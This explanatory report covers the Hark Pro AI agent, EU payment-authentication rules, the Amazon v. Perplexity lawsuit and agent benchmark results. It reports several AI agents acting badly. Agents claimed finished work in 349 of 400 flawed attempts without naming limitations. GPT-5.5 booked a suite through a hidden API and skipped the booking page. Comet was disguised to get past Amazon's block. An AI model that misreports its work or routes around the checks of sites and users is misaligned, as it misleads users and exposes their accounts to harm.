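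Banks may skip this check for online payments of up to €30, until the skipped payments reach a limit on their number or total. They may also skip it for larger payments that they judge to be low-risk, up to €500 if their fraud rates are low enough, and for payments to shops on the customer's list of trusted payees. A sandwich might therefore go through without approval, while a flight usually wouldn't. For subscriptions, the customer authenticates once when agreeing to future charges, and the merchant then collects them. That could suit an agent that orders groceries from the same shop every week, but not one that looks for the cheapest florist each time.

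Users shouldn't get around the check by giving the agent their banking login or access to the codes. PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable care of their security details, and a customer who is grossly negligent can lose the right to a refund.

EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025 to replace PSD2 with a new regulation and a third directive, which keep strong authentication. The European Commission's original proposal would have let the two authentication elements come from the same category if they were independent, but this would make little difference to an agent that has neither. The new rules have a transition period, so PSD2 still applied when Hark Pro launched.

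According to an unconfirmed report, Hark has also delayed its payment functions in Europe. This is plausible, because Hark would have to build a way for the agent to wait for the bank's approval and recover when it doesn't come. But PSD2 doesn't forbid an agent from preparing a purchase that its user then approves, so the law alone wouldn't force a delay. Vargas mentions regional restrictions in connection with memory, not payments, and Hark's August press release doesn't mention Europe.

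### Can a website refuse the agent?

A user's permission may not be enough if the website objects. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in a federal court in California over the agent in its Comet browser, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there.

Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud. It argued that Comet's agent entered the private areas of its store without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop, and when Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon also argued that such agents endanger customers' data and make shopping worse. It wanted agents to identify themselves and to respect a shop's decision about whether to let them in.

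Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has the same rights as the customer, whether the agent is a person or a program. It said that Comet keeps login details on the customer's device. It also accused Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising income, since an agent doesn't look at sponsored products. Amazon's position is somewhat awkward because its own Buy for Me feature buys products from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers.

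In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found Amazon likely to win its case and ordered Perplexity, for the time being, to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. She saw strong evidence that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and in her view the law on computer fraud required both. About a week later, an appeals court suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's request for a longer stay, without deciding who was right.

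The judge's reasoning has a precedent in a 2016 ruling by the same appeals court against Power Ventures, which had entered Facebook accounts with the users' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared the company to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box, and said the friend's consent doesn't help him if the bank has thrown him out. Perplexity can answer that Comet runs on the customer's own computer and is closer to a browser than to an outside company logging in. This distinction seems fair, but it is hard to reconcile with disguising the agent after Amazon had objected.

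Hark would find that answer harder to use, because Handoff logs in from Hark's own servers, as Power Ventures did from its own, and Hark can't claim that the login stays on the user's device. Websites can also recognise traffic from data centres more easily than traffic from a home connection. In a case about LinkedIn profiles, the appeals court held in 2022 that collecting data anyone can see probably doesn't break the computer-fraud law, so the search for a dentist, which uses public pages, carries much less legal risk than a purchase.

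A company that doesn't want agents on its website can close the accounts of people who use them, without going to court. LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members to use bots or other unauthorised automated methods to access the service or send messages, and Hark lists messaging candidates on LinkedIn among Handoff's sample tasks. Unless Hark has an arrangement with LinkedIn, a recruiter who follows that example could lose the account and the contacts in it.

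## October to December 2026: the Mac app, rival agents and new tests

Hark released a Mac app for Hark Pro at the end of October, just over three weeks after the launch. According to Vargas, the assistant still works through the cloud computer. Mac users could already open Hark Pro in a browser tab, so the app seems to be mainly a handier way to reach the same agent.

With the user's permission, a Mac app can do more than a browser tab, such as read local files, see the screen and control other programs. With that access, Hark Pro could find a receipt in the Downloads folder and pass it to the cloud computer, but an attacker who fooled the agent could also steal more. It is unclear whether Hark's app asks for any of these permissions.

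Hark reportedly plans to release its own devices in 2027, later than it suggested in March.

It is also unclear how many people use Hark Pro and whether it has had outages or security incidents. As of early December 2026, no independent test of the finished product appears to be public. The human review of Handoff's Online-Mind2Web runs took place before the launch and didn't cover the proactive cards. Several tests published since June show how well similar agents handle office work, errands and long projects, but none includes results for Hark Pro.

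### Rival agents

An agent's location decides much of what it can reach. Four of the agents on offer in late 2026 differ clearly in this respect:

| Agent | Where it works | What it can reach | Who supplies the model | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hark Pro | Hark's cloud computers | Websites and connected accounts | Hark, from an unnamed base model | Free, $20 or $100 a month |
| Claude Cowork | The user's desktop | Desktop programs, files and websites | Anthropic | Part of a Claude subscription |
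| OpenClaw | The user's hardware or a rented server | Messaging apps, calendar, email and files | A provider the user chooses | Free software, but the user pays for the model and any server |
| Perplexity's Personal Computer | The user's Mac and Perplexity's servers | Local files, other apps and websites | Several companies | A plan with a credit limit |

OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent, can run continuously at home, according to MK. The consultant in Bengaluru who has OpenClaw summarise his email also uses it to turn on his PC remotely and vacuum particular rooms. Handoff works from a data centre, so it can control household devices only if they have an online service it can log in to. But a Hark Pro user doesn't have to keep a machine running or install updates.

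Personal Computer is a compromise between the two. Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users* reports that it can use local files and apps but does most of the heavy work in the cloud, partly to reduce the strain on the Mac. It also divides jobs among several companies' models, giving deep research to Google's Gemini, for example. Perplexity can therefore adopt a better model soon after its release, but it depends on suppliers that sell competing agents.

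Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark compete with Hark Pro for ordinary consumers, and Muse has the same monthly prices. Meta and Google also train their own models. Google runs Gmail and Google Calendar, so unlike Hark, it can give its agent access to them without sending the user's data to another company. Meta has a similar advantage with WhatsApp and Instagram, but few people receive their bills and flight confirmations there.

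OpenAI has moved from Operator to general models that can also use a computer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, organise a calendar and draft summaries in the user's email. The model can also analyse scientific data and build websites.

### Office work in a browser

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, published results from a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent received a short brief and the files it needed. It could see the screen only through screenshots and act only through clicks and keystrokes, and it had 120 turns for most tasks. A program that used no AI model then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

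GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. This average includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks completed perfectly. Most of the missing points came from two tasks that required following a drawn line. Opus scored 100% on the other 50. The firm tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the best models.

Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks with coding tools instead of the browser. The top models scored two or three points higher, at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 instead of $0.17, and one by Opus cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. A short program can fill a whole column at once, while an agent in the browser has to click, type and check a new screenshot. But this works only if the agent can access the underlying file. Customers can't order dinner from DoorDash by editing a file,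 so Handoff would still have to click through the site.

Terra, Opus and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading values was the larger problem, causing between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited.

In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and didn't mention any limitation. If an agent enters $1,230 from a receipt for $1,280 and reports that it has filed the expenses, the user has little reason to check.

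Handoff may misread less on ordinary websites because it also uses the page code, where a price is usually exact text. The page code wouldn't help much in Office for the web, which draws much of its interface on a canvas. The browser treats a canvas as a picture, so the code doesn't contain the spreadsheet's grid.

### Errands and whole projects

Agents do worse when they have to find the information themselves. *EverydayBench* (2026) sets 77 everyday tasks, including product recommendations and travel plans, and checks the results against the user's constraints and current evidence on the web. Two of the 23 agent configurations tied for first place, each passing 42 tasks (54.55%). Both used Anthropic's Claude Code, one with Opus 5.5 and the other with Fable 5.1. Across all agents and tasks, 32.30% of runs passed.

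The OpenClaw Foundation's ShellBench gives agents short requests in realistic workspaces that contain emails, calendar exports, receipts and PDFs. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents with leading models fail to finish about 40% of its 100 tasks. These two tests are closer than the office tasks to Hark's advertised errands.

HandsOffBench tests whether an agent can carry out an entire project without help. Its 32 projects come from people with varied backgrounds and take place in a simulated world with 70 web applications. The subtasks depend on one another. To organise a family reunion, for example, an agent might have to choose a date based on the guests' replies, rent a house for that date and send everyone the address. If it misreads one reply, it may rent the house for the wrong weekend.

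A project can take thousands of steps, and graders check each project against an average of 195 criteria. Chua reports that the best model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No system completed a whole project. The agents also did substantially worse on subtasks inside a project than on the same subtasks alone, graded the same way, so the difficulty of the subtasks can't explain the whole failure.

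### OSWorld 2.0 and its current scores

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 workflows. The median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. The lab built its own versions of 31 web services, including email and banking, so it could control their contents and check the final state.

One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the reimbursement rules, find the right amount among untidy receipts, match it with email and bank records, and look up employee details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking a simulated user.

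A task in the test has about 27 checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test produces two scores. The strict score counts only the tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed.

| Agent | Strict score (%) | Partial score (%) | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | $25.50 |
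| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with StateAct | 26.9 | 61.6 | $7.80 |
| Simular Sai | 28.25 | 73.0 | $15.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | – |

The first two rows come from the original study in June. *StateAct* describes a harness that works mainly through code and clicks only when necessary. The other three are developers' own results, as listed by Steel.dev. Simular helped create the test. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on modified tasks with modified grading, so that score isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

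Fable 5.1 led the strict ranking on 1 September with 41.7%, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), and this appears to be the best published result as of early December. Even allowing for the changes to the test, the best score has probably risen a great deal since June. Newer models may do better. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional work, the best result in July was 26.2%, according to Steelman Labs. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* now lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on version 1.1, though the change of version may account for some of the rise.

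These newest models still have trouble with real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None of the six met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Why short tasks can look solved while long ones fail

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all $n$ steps right is

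$$P = p^n$$

| Success per step | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 74% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

Agents needed about 30 steps for a task in the original OSWorld, and leading agents need about 300 in OSWorld 2.0. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would do quite well on the first test but fail nearly every task on the second. Errors also add up across whole errands. Handoff completed 97.67% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, but at that rate it would complete 30 such tasks in a row only about 49% of the time.

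Progress can also look sudden for the same reason. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. On *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), which tests building complete web products, one family of models went from 3% to 53% on the public products in three releases.

But real steps aren't independent. For one thing, an agent can correct its mistakes. If it repairs a share $r$ of them before they do any harm, the formula becomes

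$$P = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 300 steps about 5% of the time. If it also repaired 80% of its mistakes, that would rise to about 55%. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors, often skipped the final check, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Better checking could therefore make agents considerably more successful at long tasks, even if their clicks became no more accurate.

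Other mistakes make later steps less likely to succeed. An agent that records the wrong date may carry out every later step correctly and still end up with the wrong booking. A long task also gives the agent more to remember. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents lost track of requirements and missed messages that arrived while they were working. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The longest tasks may also be harder in other ways, so Chua's comparison of identical subtasks is better evidence that length itself makes agents fail more often.

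Successes and failures also cluster by task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 54.8% of checkpoints on average in OSWorld 2.0. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete the whole task less than once in ten million attempts. It completed about one in five tasks, because it did some perfectly and others badly.

ViBench 2.0 shows a milder version of this. It has 17 products and 544 test plans, or 32 per product on average. If each plan had a 98% chance of passing and failures were independent, 52% of products would fully work. Catasta reports that the three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans and delivered a working product in at most 65% of builds, so the simple formula would be somewhat too pessimistic here.

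Trying again helps less when failures cluster on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis tested four models repeatedly, and 29% to 54% of each model's losses were on items it got wrong every time. If an agent fails an errand because it misunderstands a website's calendar, it will probably misunderstand it again on the next attempt. The user would then do better to give it a more specific instruction or take over.

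### What advantage could a specialist keep?

Steelman Labs, itself a specialist, argues that large general models are poor at operating interfaces and rely on expensive workarounds. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. It found an internal API in the site's source code and sent the reservation there instead of using the booking page. On a real site, this could skip a warning about cancellation fees or get the user's account blocked. Steelman Labs proposes using one model to plan and another to control the mouse, which would give specialists an obvious role.

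The company has an interest in this conclusion, and its argument dates from July. By December, five general models had lost no points to clicking errors on the office tasks. Steelman Labs also notes that people still do much better at games that demand quick reactions, but few errands depend on reaction time. On ordinary websites, accurate clicking alone probably won't keep a specialist ahead for long.

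A low price is a more useful advantage, though general models are becoming cheaper too. GPT-6.1 Terra averaged $0.17 per attempt on the office tasks without using code, close to the estimated $0.14 for a 50-step errand with Handoff. The two kinds of task can require very different amounts of input, so Terra may still cost much more than Handoff for the same work. But Hark can no longer assume that a strong general model costs over 20 times as much, as GPT-5.5 appeared to in August.

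A small company can also compete through its harness. StateAct raised Claude Opus 4.8's strict score by more than six points while cutting the cost to about a ninth. It clicked in only 28 of the 108 tasks, yet a version without clicking had a partial score of 45.9%, lower than the original screenshot agent's. *StateAct* also reports results for an in-house 31-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 7.6% to 43.2% with the harness. This suggests that a good harness can greatly improve a modest model's performance. However, Hark's larger rivals can copy a published idea as easily as Hark can.

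Hark might also benefit from having no shop or advertising business. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which could give them a reason to steer an agent's purchases. A subscription company has less reason to do so, and some users may value that enough to connect their email to a startup.

There is still a strong case that general models will remove the specialist's advantage. Each new model can improve planning, reading and clicking at once, and its developer can spread the cost over programming, research and every other use. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes to score 65.7%. Many people already pay for a general assistant. If that assistant can also book a dentist appointment, a separate $20-a-month subscription has to be noticeably better or cheaper to be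 worth buying.

Hark could benefit from this progress by moving Handoff to a better base model whenever one becomes available for further training. It could then compete on price and on the design of the cards. That would be much cheaper than pre-training its own model, which Hark said in August it planned to do. Hark's own model would justify the expense only if it did something for users that a model built on someone else's base couldn't.
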